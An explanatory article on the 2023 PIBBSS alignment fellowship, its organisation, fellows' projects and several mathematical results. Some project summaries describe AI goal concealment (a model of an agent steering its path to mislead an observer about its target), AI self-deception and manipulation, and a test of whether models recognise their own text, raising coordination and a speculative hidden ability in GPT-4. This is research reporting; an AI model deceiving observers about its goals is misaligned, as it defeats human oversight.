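# The 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship and its symposium

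## What was the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, and how was it run?

The PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship is a three-month programme for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems, such as brains, ant colonies, economies or legal systems. Each fellow takes on a project in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and most work with a mentor from that field. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, the research initiative behind the programme. The first edition ran in summer 2022, and the second, in 2023, had 18 fellows.

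Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021, according to a later PIBBSS fundraising page. Ammann ran the 2023 fellowship with Dušan Nešić, who had led operations since autumn 2022. *Retrospective*, their February 2024 account of the programme, gives two reasons for running it. They believed that many fields outside computer science and machine learning had useful, perhaps critical, knowledge to contribute to AI safety, and they knew of no other programme that aimed to give people from those fields a way into technical safety research.

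The rationale for the fellowship depends mostly on the belief about other fields, which the organisers call a bet. PIBBSS had explained this belief in December 2022, in reflections on the first edition. It argued that thinking about advanced AI needs more grounding in real cases, and that biologists, neuroscientists and economists already understand many real cases of complex, intelligent behaviour. The organisers cautioned that natural systems and AI designs may differ in ways that break the analogy, and said they were sceptical of interdisciplinary work done for its own sake.

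The 2022 results gave them some reason for the caution. Projects on the general theory of agents, complex systems or minds went comparatively well, because alignment researchers already ask similar questions in similar words to decision theorists, for example. Projects that tried to apply ideas from other fields to present-day machine learning struggled more. For example, someone who wants to use evolutionary theory to explain how a neural network learns first has to work out what in the network corresponds to what in an evolving population, and nobody had a good enough account of that. The projects of this kind that made progress tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

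### From application to closing retreat

PIBBSS invited applications in January 2023, with a deadline of 5 February, and held two online information sessions in the last weekend of January. In a description for people publicising the fellowship, PIBBSS (2023) listed evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics and sociology among the fields it sought, promised 10 to 12 weeks of project work, and named the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague as its partner. The typical fellow was a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc. On average, the 2023 fellows had about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows, which matters when comparing the two years.

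The programme opened with a retreat in mid-June. TJ had developed reading groups to bring the fellows up to speed on the main issues in AI risk, and a series of speakers introduced them to different lines of safety research. The fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then all moved to Prague for the remaining six weeks and worked from a shared office called Fixed Point. A closing retreat followed in mid-September, and then the symposium. The retreats lasted four or five days each, and some of the mentors and other safety researchers also attended. A photograph caption in PIBBSS's call for the 2024 fellowship suggests that at least one retreat took place outside Prague.

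The organisers gave slightly different dates for the fellowship. Nora and Dusan say it ran from mid-June to mid-September, while the symposium announcement gives June to August. The announcement probably covers only the main working months. The difference matters little, except that the shorter dates make it seem odd that the fellows gave their talks in late September.

Running the fellowship took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs, split between two people. Outside collaborators did smaller tasks, such as helping to evaluate applications, leading reading groups and building software to manage applications.

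The CV of one fellow, Ninell Oldenburg, records $10,000 for the fellowship, or roughly $3,300 a month over three months, a little above the $3,000 monthly stipend of 2022. The organisers also provided accommodation in Prague. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $239,000 to PIBBSS for a summer research fellowship for academics. That grant very likely paid for the 2023 edition, since Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), the record of a later award, mentions earlier support from Open Philanthropy in March 2023. If every fellow received $10,000, the payments to fellows totalled $180,000, about three quarters of the grant.

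### Mentors, and fellows without one

Eleven mentors took part. Most worked with one fellow and some with two. A handful of fellows pursued their own research without a mentor.

The first edition of the fellowship had 14 mentors for 20 fellows. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a programme that needs one for every fellow or two cannot grow faster than their supply. In its 2022 reflections, PIBBSS raised the idea of running part of the fellowship with less mentoring, or none, and having the organisers and other fellows help instead, but admitted that this would be hard to do well. In 2023, a fellow could go without a mentor only if the organisers were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the person could work independently. Nora and Dusan judged afterwards that the arrangement had essentially worked.

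That judgement is plausible, but it covers only people whom the organisers had picked for their independence, so it is weak evidence that the format would suit a typical newcomer. Some mentors' comments support it, because they show that at least some of the fellows who had mentors also needed little supervision. One mentor wrote that the project had gone about as well as it possibly could "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Another described meetings in which the fellow reported the week's findings and the mentor mostly offered encouragement, resources and introductions. However, one fellow said that a main benefit of the summer was access to people who could give feedback on both the details and the overall value of the work.

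### What the organisers changed after 2022

The 2022 edition had a similar structure: a reading group before the start, about twelve weeks of research, a speaker series, and two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague. The organisers thought its main failing was that too little of the research reached other people. They thought at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but had not written up enough of it for others to read by the end of the summer. This was partly because fellows with academic careers to consider tended to aim for papers, which take a long time, when a forum post would have put the idea in front of critics within weeks.

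A reader of the 2022 reflections asked in the comments why the organisers had praised several projects without linking to them. The reply was that some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, some wanted to wait until their work was more mature, some were checking whether publication might do harm, and some projects were only meant to inform a mentor's research. These are respectable reasons, but outsiders still had little information by which to judge the projects.

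For 2023 the organisers made three changes: a residency for everyone, written project reports, and a public symposium. The evidence that these changes helped is weak, because it consists of the organisers' own judgement and anonymous comments they selected from a final survey, four from fellows and seven from mentors. Nora and Dusan give no tallies of the survey answers, whereas for 2022 PIBBSS reported that 8 of the 10 mentors who responded found the fellowship an equally good or better use of their time. There was also no comparison group of similar researchers who spent the summer without these changes.

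In 2022, fellows could choose to stay in Prague. In 2023, the organisers gave every fellow a desk and a place to live there for six weeks. They had not listed the optional stay among the first year's failings, so they seem to have expanded it because they already thought it valuable. They concluded that having everyone in one place contributed significantly to the research and to the fellows' understanding of AI risk and their motivation to work on it.

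The most concrete evidence that the office helped comes from a fellow who found it highly conducive to work and wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks there. One mentor spent a week in Prague and wished it had been longer. Another fellow counted about ten new actual or potential collaborators and about 30 people they would now feel comfortable approaching with a research question. However, that fellow credited the programme as a whole, and may have met as many of these people at the retreats as at the office.

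The **project reports** directly addressed the problem of output. Each fellow submitted one at the start, one in the middle and one at the end. Each report set out the research goal, the plan, the progress so far, and a "theory of change", which explained how the work was supposed to eventually reduce the risk from AI. The reports also included a "pre-mortem", an exercise in imagining that the project has failed and asking what went wrong. They were meant to give structure and some accountability to people who were working in an unfamiliar field, half the time from home.

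Nora and Dusan believe the reports greatly helped the fellows' planning and improved the amount and quality of their output. They were considerably more excited about the 2023 research than the 2022 research. Their list of all 18 fellows' projects notes only one fellow who submitted no written work, which is a small piece of harder evidence. But the fellows were also more experienced in 2023, and the organisers paid more attention to output, so any of these changes could explain the better results. One fellow became "more intentional about planning ahead" and clearer about the theory of change behind the research, as the reports were meant to encourage, but credited this to having a concrete project, a taste of full-time alignment work and a community to belong to.

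A public symposium with a fixed date gives fellows a deadline, presents their ideas to people who were not in Prague, and leaves them with a recorded talk they can share when they look for their next position.

PIBBSS announced the symposium on 2 September 2023. It took place online over four evenings, from Tuesday 19 to Friday 22 September. Sessions ran from 18:00 to about 21:00 in Prague (9:00 to noon in California). Each speaker had 30 minutes, including questions. At the end of the evening, each speaker moved to a separate breakout room, where listeners could join them to keep talking. One link gave access to the whole event, so people could drop in for a single talk.

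The announcement lists 15 talks, four on each evening except Thursday, which had three. Tuesday's talks were mostly about the nature of agency and abstraction. Wednesday's covered social norms, groups of AI systems, misuse, and liability law. Thursday's were about the inner workings and behaviour of trained models, and Friday's were about decision theory and causal accounts of agency. Two talks were still untitled in the announcement. The forum post gives only titles and times, and links to an agenda with descriptions. The organisers planned to record most of the talks and put them on YouTube.

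About 170 different people attended at some point over the four evenings, a respectable audience for research by newcomers to a small field. This total is the one plain number among the evidence for the three changes, but it doesn't measure how many people heard any given talk. Nora and Dusan considered the event well attended and a natural end to the programme.

### What came next

On 10 October 2023, less than three weeks after the last talk, PIBBSS opened a programme for research affiliates. The fellowship's three months were short for research, and the organisers saw more value in supporting people for longer. They offered $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve, and looked for researchers who already understood alignment well and could direct their own work. Like the fellows, affiliates had to submit reports, in their case every quarter. While choosing the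 first group, PIBBSS told donors that it expected to take about four to six people, that each additional affiliate would cost $35,000 for six months, and that it would have liked to make at least two more offers. The first full-time affiliates started in January 2024.

The fellowship ran again in summer 2024, and the organisers' choices that year suggest which parts of the 2023 design they trusted. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 edition, they kept the reports and the symposium, but lengthened the residency from six weeks to the full three months and moved it to LISA, a shared AI safety workspace in London. They also hired a dedicated director for the programme. They dropped the closing retreat to save money and later regretted it, because they had underestimated how much the fellows valued a clear ending.

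Ammann announced in *New Executive Team & Board* in July 2024 that she was leaving the directorship for a post at ARIA, a British government research funder, and joining the new board of PIBBSS. Nešić and Lucas Teixeira, who had been managing the affiliates' research, took over.

The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. It described itself as "formerly PIBBSS" in a post advertising jobs and fellowships with deadlines in January 2026. Good Ventures still used the old name for grants awarded in April 2025, so the change probably came between those dates. The fellowship has kept the old initials. In its call for a first southern-hemisphere edition, scheduled for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS reported more than 73 alumni and again promised a shared office, a retreat at each end and a closing symposium.

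## What did the eighteen fellows work on, and where did they go next?

Most of the fellows drew on the study of natural systems, such as brains, cells and ant colonies, and only a few on the study of social systems. Nora and Dusan had not planned this, and still thought there were lessons to learn from social systems, but PIBBSS had found more interest among people in neuroscience, evolutionary theory, natural philosophy and dynamical systems (the mathematics of things that change over time).

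The 15 speakers on the symposium programme that PIBBSS (2023) announced do not include Erin Cooper, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier or Sambita Modak.

| Fellow | Subject of the project | Symposium talk |
|---|---|---|
| Aysja Johnson | Why minds favour some concepts over others | Tuesday |
| Giles Howdle | Systems that see themselves as having intentions | Tuesday |
| George Deane | The same, and self-deception in AI | Tuesday |
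| Urte Laukaityte | Memory and looking ahead in AI systems | Tuesday (untitled) |
| Brady Pelkey | Causal accounts of agency | Friday |
| Cecilia Wood | Agents that can change their own goals | Friday |
| Tom Ringstrom | A mathematical model of deception | Friday (untitled) |
| Erin Cooper | Manipulation by AI, and trust in it | None |
| Eleni Angelou | How to study the behaviour of language models | Thursday |
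| Nischal Mainali | The geometry of activity inside language models | Thursday |
| Matthew Lutz | Army ants as a model for groups of AI systems | Wednesday |
| Sambita Modak | Evolution in and among language models | None |
| Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier | Risks from groups of language models | None |
| Sammy Martin | Catastrophic misuse of AI | Wednesday |
| Guillaume Corlouer | How neural networks move through training | Thursday |
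| Ninell Oldenburg | How artificial agents learn social norms | Wednesday |
| Martín Soto | Updateless decision theory | Friday |
| Gabriel Weil | Liability law for AI developers | Wednesday |

Corlouer, Oldenburg and Soto did mathematical or computational work, and Weil wrote on tort law. The other 14 projects were a mixture of philosophy, theory and small experiments. Nora and Dusan's list does not match fellows with mentors and rarely gives a fellow's home discipline, although some project descriptions make the discipline fairly clear.

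### Agency and abstraction

Aysja Johnson started from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth had proposed. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. The concept of a tree, for example, lets someone predict a good deal about an object without keeping track of every leaf. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes the hypothesis as the claim that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same abstractions, then argues against it. If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI system would probably use concepts that people could recognise, which would make it easier to check what the system was thinking and tell it what to do.

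Johnson suggested that energy limits explain the convergence. Thinking uses energy, which living cells supply through a molecule called ATP. Natural abstractions take less energy to use than unnatural ones, so an agent with limited energy should come to favour them. This argument seems most convincing for creatures with similar senses and energy budgets. It isn't enough to show that AI would converge with animals, because a data centre has far more power than a brain, and a system with unusual sensors might need little energy to use unusual abstractions. The second half of the project used case studies to clarify what agency and life are, on the premise that science can come to understand life.

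Giles Howdle and George Deane worked together on what they called auto-intentional agency. The idea draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this with chess programs, because it is easier to assume that the program wants to protect its queen than to read its code. Howdle and Deane considered a system that predicts its own behaviour this way, by attributing goals to itself. They explored whether it might learn to plan well in doing so and then begin to seek power.

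If they were right, a system could end up with goals that nobody had built into it. This depends on whether a system's description of itself influences what it does. A program could produce fluent sentences about its own intentions that had no effect on its next action, and a conceptual project can't determine whether that is true of a given system.

Deane also had a project on self-deception. Cognitive scientists have identified "motivated inattention", a habit of not looking at certain things, as a common factor in many mental disorders, and have linked it to delusional beliefs. Deane asked whether something similar could happen in an AI system. This matters for safety because a system that had deceived itself could give a false answer without lying.

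Brady Pelkey compared accounts of what it means to act for a purpose. Researchers who study causal incentives draw an agent's situation as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and use it to work out what the agent has reason to control. Pelkey connected this work with dynamical causal models, which track how causes and effects change over time, and compared both with richer ideas of intentional action that are harder to put into formulas.

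Urte Laukaityte studied how memory contributes to an AI system's ability to look ahead. The project used an idea from the biologist Michael Levin, who measures a mind by its "cognitive light cone". *Cognitive Lightcone*, a set of online notes, defines this as the region of space and time in which a system can take in information, model the future and pursue goals. A bacterium looking for sugar has a far smaller light cone than a person saving for a grandchild's education. The measure doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so researchers can in principle apply it to AI. Language models are an awkward case because the 2023 models had learned from an enormous amount of text but remembered nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around them saved it.

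Others have continued this kind of comparison. *Cognition spaces* (2026) treats cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, which systems can have to different degrees. It places brains, cells without nerves, and combinations of humans and AI in three "spaces" of possible minds, and finds that real systems fill these spaces very unevenly.

### Changing goals and hiding them

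Economists usually model a rational agent with a theory from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, it acts as though it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. The theory treats the utilities as fixed, and Cecilia Wood asked what changes when an agent can rewrite its own utility function or its way of making decisions. Wood has degrees in mathematics and philosophy and in economics, according to LSE's page *Cecilia Wood*.

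According to an old argument, the agent would leave its goals alone. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this argument back at least to Schmidhuber in 2007 and Omohundro in 2008. The agent would judge a proposed change by its current goals, which a future self with different goals would serve badly. The review adds that the argument assumes the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour, and has goals that do not themselves favour the change.

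This argument applies to agents that maximise. Some safety proposals instead use milder agents. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of its options, because the option it rates highest might be extreme and one its designers never considered. This offers little protection if the agent would choose to rewrite itself as a maximiser.

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect only if every successor it would build thinks like it in that respect. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, does not meet this condition. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might equally approve of building a maximiser, since the maximiser's results would also be good enough.

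Wood found that self-modifying agents need a broader framework than vNM, and applied the framework to milder kinds of optimisation to see whether a self-modifying agent would keep them. The answer isn't in the retrospective's summary, but one mentor told the organisers that a fellow had proved two theorems, which are among the most definite results of the summer. The first is that weak reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, which roughly means that the agent will later carry out the plans it makes now. The second gives necessary and sufficient conditions for strong reflective stability. The mentor's comment is anonymous, but Wood's symposium talk had reflective stability in its title, so the theorems are almost certainly Wood's.

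Tom Ringstrom built a mathematical model of how an agent might hide its goals. It starts with an observer who watches an agent move through a maze and tries to work out which of several targets it is heading for. Ringstrom proposed using linearly solvable Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state and incurs a penalty whenever it steers away from the way it would otherwise drift. Each target *g* has a "desirability" function *z*, which is higher in states from which the agent can reach the target with a smaller total penalty.

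These models make the observer's task easy. Provided the cost of a step doesn't depend on the target, nearly everything in the probability of a path cancels, and the observer's updated belief depends only on where the path started and where it has got to:

P(*g*, given the path) ∝ P(*g*) × *z*(current state) / *z*(starting state)

The observer multiplies each target's initial probability by how much more reachable the agent's movement has made that target. Ringstrom therefore proposed that an observer needs only a prior and one desirability function for each target.

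An agent that can do the same calculation can predict what the observer will conclude. It can then take a longer route to make the wrong target look likely. Ringstrom aimed to write down cost functions for this kind of control and to identify what an agent needs in order to deceive. The approach is hard to apply in practice because the observer must start with a list of possible targets, which people who worry about deceptive AI usually don't have.

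Erin Cooper studied deception in communication between AI systems and users. The project aimed to distinguish deceptive or manipulative exchanges from those in good faith, and to work out when a user could justifiably trust an AI system. Cooper was the only fellow who submitted no written work.

### Language models, alone and in groups

Eleni Angelou, a philosopher, began with experiments on base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. She tested how easily prompts could steer them into doing a given task. The work turned into an essay on method, which contrasted studying a model from the outside, as behavioural psychologists study people, with looking at what happens inside it, as neuroscientists do. She also used the philosophical idea of "future-proof" science to examine how mature the various arguments about AI risk are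 as science.

The question is still open. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reported that researchers were borrowing techniques from neuroscience, and quoted Martin Wattenberg of Harvard comparing a language model to a tomato plant, which someone can water and weed without knowing how it works. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that studying a model's internal activity and studying its behaviour depend on each other. On this view, methods that match internal activity to everyday mental categories such as belief are too fragile by themselves, and researchers should tie them to careful tests of behaviour in many different settings.

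Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models. Neuroscientists who study populations of neurons treat the activity of many cells at one moment as a single point in a high-dimensional space, then study the shapes that such points form. One anonymous fellow, very likely Mainali, finished the fellowship thinking that biological and artificial networks might share certain regularities, and that population geometry deserved a place in interpretability. The fellow also warned that methods from neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might turn out to be useless for this purpose.

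Matthew Lutz had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, which hunt in huge groups that no single ant directs. By 2023 people had begun to connect language models so that one model's output became another's input, and Lutz wanted to know whether such a collective could do things that a single, more powerful model couldn't. If it could, safety tests on single models would miss those abilities. Lutz ran a range of experiments on this, but the retrospective doesn't give their results. A more recent post, *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, predicts that understanding large numbers of language models will take much more theory and experiment, and leaves open whether the right concepts will come from swarms, economics, sociology or somewhere else.

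Sambita Modak's project drew on evolutionary theory and had three parts. In the first, Modak prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly in a chain and tracked how traits of the text evolved, sometimes with the model playing several roles. In the second, Modak studied groups of models that use resources spread out in space. The third was a critical review of the similarities and differences between evolution in living things and in AI systems. The first part largely avoids the difficulty that had held up the evolutionary projects of 2022, because the texts are what evolves. However, a chain of prompts has no obvious counterpart to natural selection unless the experimenter supplies one.

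Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier wrote several pieces about the risks of systems made of many language models and how to test for those risks. They included a taxonomy of "scaffolded" systems, in which ordinary software surrounds a model and lets it use tools or call other models, and a critique of MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for ethical behaviour. Hoelscher-Obermaier also questioned how far model testing reduces risk, and wrote an overview of how the pieces fit together.

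### Could the models of 2023 recognise their own writing?

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Modak and Lutz produced one of the cohort's most fully described experiments at a hackathon held by Apart Research, an AI safety group, although neither Hoelscher-Obermaier nor Modak was on the symposium programme. *Turing Mirror* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could tell their own writing from other writing. This ability could help to catch AI-written propaganda, but it might also let copies of a model recognise one another and coordinate, or lead a model that grades other models' work to favour its own.

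They started with 189 short fables by human writers, each with a moral. They gave the morals to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and asked each model to write new fables. Then they showed each model two fables at a time and asked it to pick out its own from a human's, its own from another model's, or another model's from a human's. Each pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 1,890 answers per model.

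GPT-3.5 picked out its own fable from a human's 98% of the time and from another model's 81% of the time. Claude 2 stayed close to chance (50%), except when distinguishing its own fables from human ones, where it scored 63%. GPT-4, the newer and larger OpenAI model, did worst, scoring 35% at distinguishing its own fables from another model's and 28% at distinguishing another model's from a human's.

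These percentages are corrected for the models' tendency to favour whichever fable came first, or whichever came second. If a model correctly chose the first fable 70% of the time but chose the first fable 80% of the time overall, its corrected score was 0.70 − (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.40. The correction probably makes little difference to the averages, because each pair appeared in both orders and the amount subtracted for one position should be roughly added back for the other.

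A model that couldn't tell the fables apart would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 28%, so it was detecting some real difference between them but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing its answers would have given a score of 72%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be able to recognise its own text but be unwilling to admit it, though they warned that this was very speculative. They noted that GPT-4 did badly only when the prompt contained the word "AI".

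A mundane explanation seems more likely. GPT-3.5, which nobody suspected of hiding anything, also scored only about 35% at telling another model's fables from human ones, so both models may just have been wrong about what AI writing looks like. The experiment also used only one wording for each task, and a different wording might have changed the results.

Researchers have since returned to the question with newer models. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, shared the worry about security and designed a test in which models write "security questions" like those a bank uses to check a customer's identity. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that the models it tested could not reliably recognise their own output. They could generally identify their own model family, but when asked who wrote a text, they mostly answered GPT or Claude. Their written reasoning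 often linked good writing with those two families. This fits the duller explanation of the 2023 result, since a model that judges authorship by quality can be wrong far more often than chance. Some other experiments have found chat models scoring above chance, so the answer depends a good deal on the model and the task.

### Misuse

Sammy Martin asked what could go wrong even if AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) covers catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions about how to use very powerful AI. The starting point was a 2019 survey of researchers by Clarke and colleagues. Judging by the medians, respondents put about 40% of the probability of an AI catastrophe on war, misuse and "other" scenarios, rather than on a takeover by AI. Their median confidence in their answers was low, at 2 out of 7.

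Martin sorted these scenarios by how they end. "War" covers AI-driven wars that wipe out humanity. "Totalitarianism" covers a permanent and plainly terrible social order. "Decay" covers a gradual weakening of civilisation, for example through failing infrastructure or the spread of weapons to terrorists. A fourth category, for futures that look acceptable but lose most of their possible value, was outside the scope of the report. Martin then scored scenarios from 1 to 10 on how likely they were and, separately, on how likely they were to end in existential catastrophe.

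Martin rated war the biggest threat, moderately plausible and highly severe. Totalitarianism was rated less plausible, because totalitarian states are rare, and decay more plausible but less severe. Among eight weapons technologies, bioweapons and cyberattacks were the most worrying in the near term, because they depend heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain. Martin also noted that some remedies conflict. Surveillance might be necessary to stop terrorists from building such weapons, but it could continue after it was no longer needed and become a tool of dictatorship.

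Martin acknowledges that the scores came from intuition, so the ranking may partly reflect which disasters are easiest to picture. War is easy to picture because it has many precedents and clear steps from cause to catastrophe. Decay scored lower on severity because it had no obvious path to existential catastrophe, but a less obvious one could exist. The report's list of specific scenarios is probably more useful than its ranking.

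The published version is dated October 2024, about 13 months after the symposium. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* summarised it in December 2024. Martin also wrote a piece on six broad strategies for governing transformative AI development.

### Where the fellows went

The organisers were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows stayed committed to AI risk after the summer. They believed the fellowship had caused more people to move into the field than in 2022, but gave no count for either year. The 2023 fellows were also more experienced, so more of them had an established line of work to leave.

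By February 2024, according to Nora and Dusan, fellows had published research on AI safety and taught university courses on it. Others had joined the Astra fellowship or organisations such as Apart Research and the Transformative Futures Institute, and some had become PIBBSS research affiliates.

According to her own page, Wood later took part in another AI safety fellowship, in Mexico City, and is now a doctoral candidate at the London School of Economics, where she applies economic theory to AI security. This is close to what the organisers had hoped for, because she has stayed in her own discipline and is using its tools on the problem.

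Angelou also remained in philosophy, but has taken jobs in AI safety as well. CUNY Graduate Center's page *Eleni Angelou* lists her as a doctoral candidate who spent 2023–24 as a visiting researcher at Berkeley. In autumn 2024 she taught an undergraduate course at Queens College in New York on the problem of making AI safe to deploy and aligned with human values (Angelou, 2024, *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Fall 2024*). She later worked on AI policy as a winter fellow at GovAI, a research centre. MATS's page *Eleni Angelou* now lists her as a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, while her doctoral research uses Dennett's intentional stance, among other ideas, to model how language models think and behave.

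## What did three of the mathematical projects find?

The projects by Corlouer, Oldenburg and Soto all involved Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its prior) and revises them as evidence comes in (giving its posterior). Corlouer asked whether the usual way of training a neural network gives the same result as Bayesian learning. Oldenburg built agents that use Bayesian reasoning to work out a group's unwritten rules. Soto asked when an agent would do better to act on its prior and ignore what it has learned since.

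### Does training settle in the flattest place?

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and its loss measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples and changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A batch is only a sample of the data, so every step contains some random error, called gradient noise.

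The loss forms a landscape, with a horizontal direction for each parameter and the loss as the height. Many low points can be equally good, but some are flatter than others. To keep the loss below 0.0001, a parameter w has to stay within 0.01 of zero if the loss near the minimum is w², but only within 0.1 if the loss is w⁴. The w⁴ minimum is "degenerate", meaning the loss has zero curvature in at least one direction.

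Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a Bayesian learner behaves on such a landscape. If several minima fit the data equally well, and the loss near one of them is w^(2k), then after n examples the posterior probability around that minimum is roughly proportional to n^(−1/(2k)). The probability around the w⁴ minimum therefore grows relative to that around the w² minimum by a factor of roughly n^(1/4), which is 10 after 10,000 examples, and the w⁴ minimum eventually has almost all the probability. The theory also predicts that the flattest solutions make the smallest errors on new data. If SGD also tended to find these solutions, this could help explain why trained networks do well on examples outside their training data.

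In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer compared many runs of SGD with the Bayesian posterior on landscapes with one or two parameters. SGD reached the flattest minimum in two of these landscapes. The first had one parameter and a ridge between an ordinary minimum and a degenerate one. When the learning rate was high enough and the ordinary minimum sharp enough, almost all the runs crossed to the degenerate minimum, and the fraction still in the ordinary minimum fell exponentially.

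Corlouer's explanation is that an unusual batch occasionally pushes a run far up the side of the sharp minimum, where the slope is so steep that the next step can carry it over the ridge. This would explain why runs escaped more easily when the two minima were moved further apart. The move raised the ridge, but it also made the ordinary minimum sharper. Batch size mattered much less.

The second landscape had two parameters and a valley whose level floor led to a point that was flat in both directions. The valley curved upwards on either side, and noise kept pushing the runs off the floor and onto the slopes. These slopes became gentler towards the flattest point, so the downhill direction from anywhere on them pointed partly towards it. The runs therefore zigzagged along the valley until they reached that point.

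In two other landscapes, SGD got stuck. One had two degenerate minima, and runs that started around the less flat one never left it during the simulations. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's movement into the next, made no difference. The other was a valley that was flat across its floor as well as along it. Runs stopped as they approached the floor and got no closer to the flattest point, although no ridge stood in the way. The Bayesian posterior instead concentrated increasingly around the flattest point as the data grew.

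A model with one parameter is enough to show why. Suppose its output for an input x is p(w)x, where p(w) = w^k, and the right answer is always zero plus some random error with variance σ². The best value of w is then 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each batch has one example, then near w = 0:

curvature of the loss = k(2k − 1) × w^(2k − 2)

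variance of the gradient noise ≈ k²σ² × w^(2k − 2)

The curvature and the noise contain the same power of w. When k = 1, that power is zero, so both are constant and SGD keeps jittering around the minimum. When k = 2, both are proportional to w² and vanish at w = 0, so a run that reaches that point stays there. Corlouer showed that noise is proportional to curvature near the minima of a class of models like this one, whose outputs are linear in the data.

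Real networks have far more parameters and don't process their data linearly, and developers usually stop training large language models before they reach a minimum. In the simulations, SGD got stuck only at points that were flat in every direction. Large networks typically have some strongly curved directions among many flat ones, so SGD probably gets completely stuck less often in them. But the simulations show that SGD and Bayesian learning can give different results, so a finding about Bayesian learners may not hold for trained networks.

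Later work is more encouraging for the theory. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) cites growing evidence that SGD tends towards flatter solutions in practice, including 2025 studies by Hoogland and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Larsson then analysed an idealised, continuous-time version of SGD with noise of equal strength everywhere and in every direction.

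The loss x⁴y² is zero along both axes but flatter around the y-axis. By Larsson's rough calculation, a run that starts on the x-axis is subject to a pull of 2/x towards the y-axis, which grows without limit as the run gets closer and then traps it there. Larsson derived a similar bias for a very general class of landscapes, but didn't prove that the process converges to the limit described. The result is compatible with Corlouer's, because Corlouer's runs got stuck when the noise died away, which never happens in Larsson's model. The method doesn't yet cover noise that follows the curvature, which Larsson names as a case of particular interest.

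### Can agents learn a group's unwritten rules?

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that learn social norms by watching others. Tan Zhi-Xuan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was Oldenburg's mentor. The agents assume that everyone else follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so if someone passes up an easy gain, they treat that as evidence of a norm against taking it.

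The setting is a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, the possible states of their world, and the actions open to each agent. At every step all the agents act, and the current state and their actions determine the probability of each next state. The game ends after a fixed number of steps. Each agent has its own reward function, which assigns a number to each change of state. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan added norms, which they defined as functions that classify an agent's history as compliant (0) or in violation (1). An agent also loses reward when it breaks a norm, and the expected loss is larger the more strongly it believes the norm is in force.

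The learning goes as follows:

1. The learner starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a probability of 5%.
2. When another agent acts, the learner calculates how likely that action would be if a particular norm were in force. It assumes that the other agent knows the norm, plans ahead, and tends to choose actions with a higher value after counting the cost of violations.
3. It compares this with how likely the action would be otherwise, and revises the norm's probability by Bayes' rule.
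4. Once the probability reaches 95%, the learner follows the norm itself.

Suppose an agent would walk around an apple on a neighbour's land 90% of the time if a norm protected the apple, but only 30% of the time if none did. Each detour triples the odds that the norm exists. The odds start at 1 to 19, so six detours raise the probability above 95%. One theft would divide the odds by seven.

The learner considers each norm separately, as if it were the only one, to avoid having to consider all of the about 3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations of 68 norms.

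Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan adapted their environment from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of games for groups of agents. An agent gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for acting. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The five norms were two prohibitions and three obligations. One obligation required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% dirty, and another required farmers to compensate the cleaners with apples. They ran each condition 13 times.

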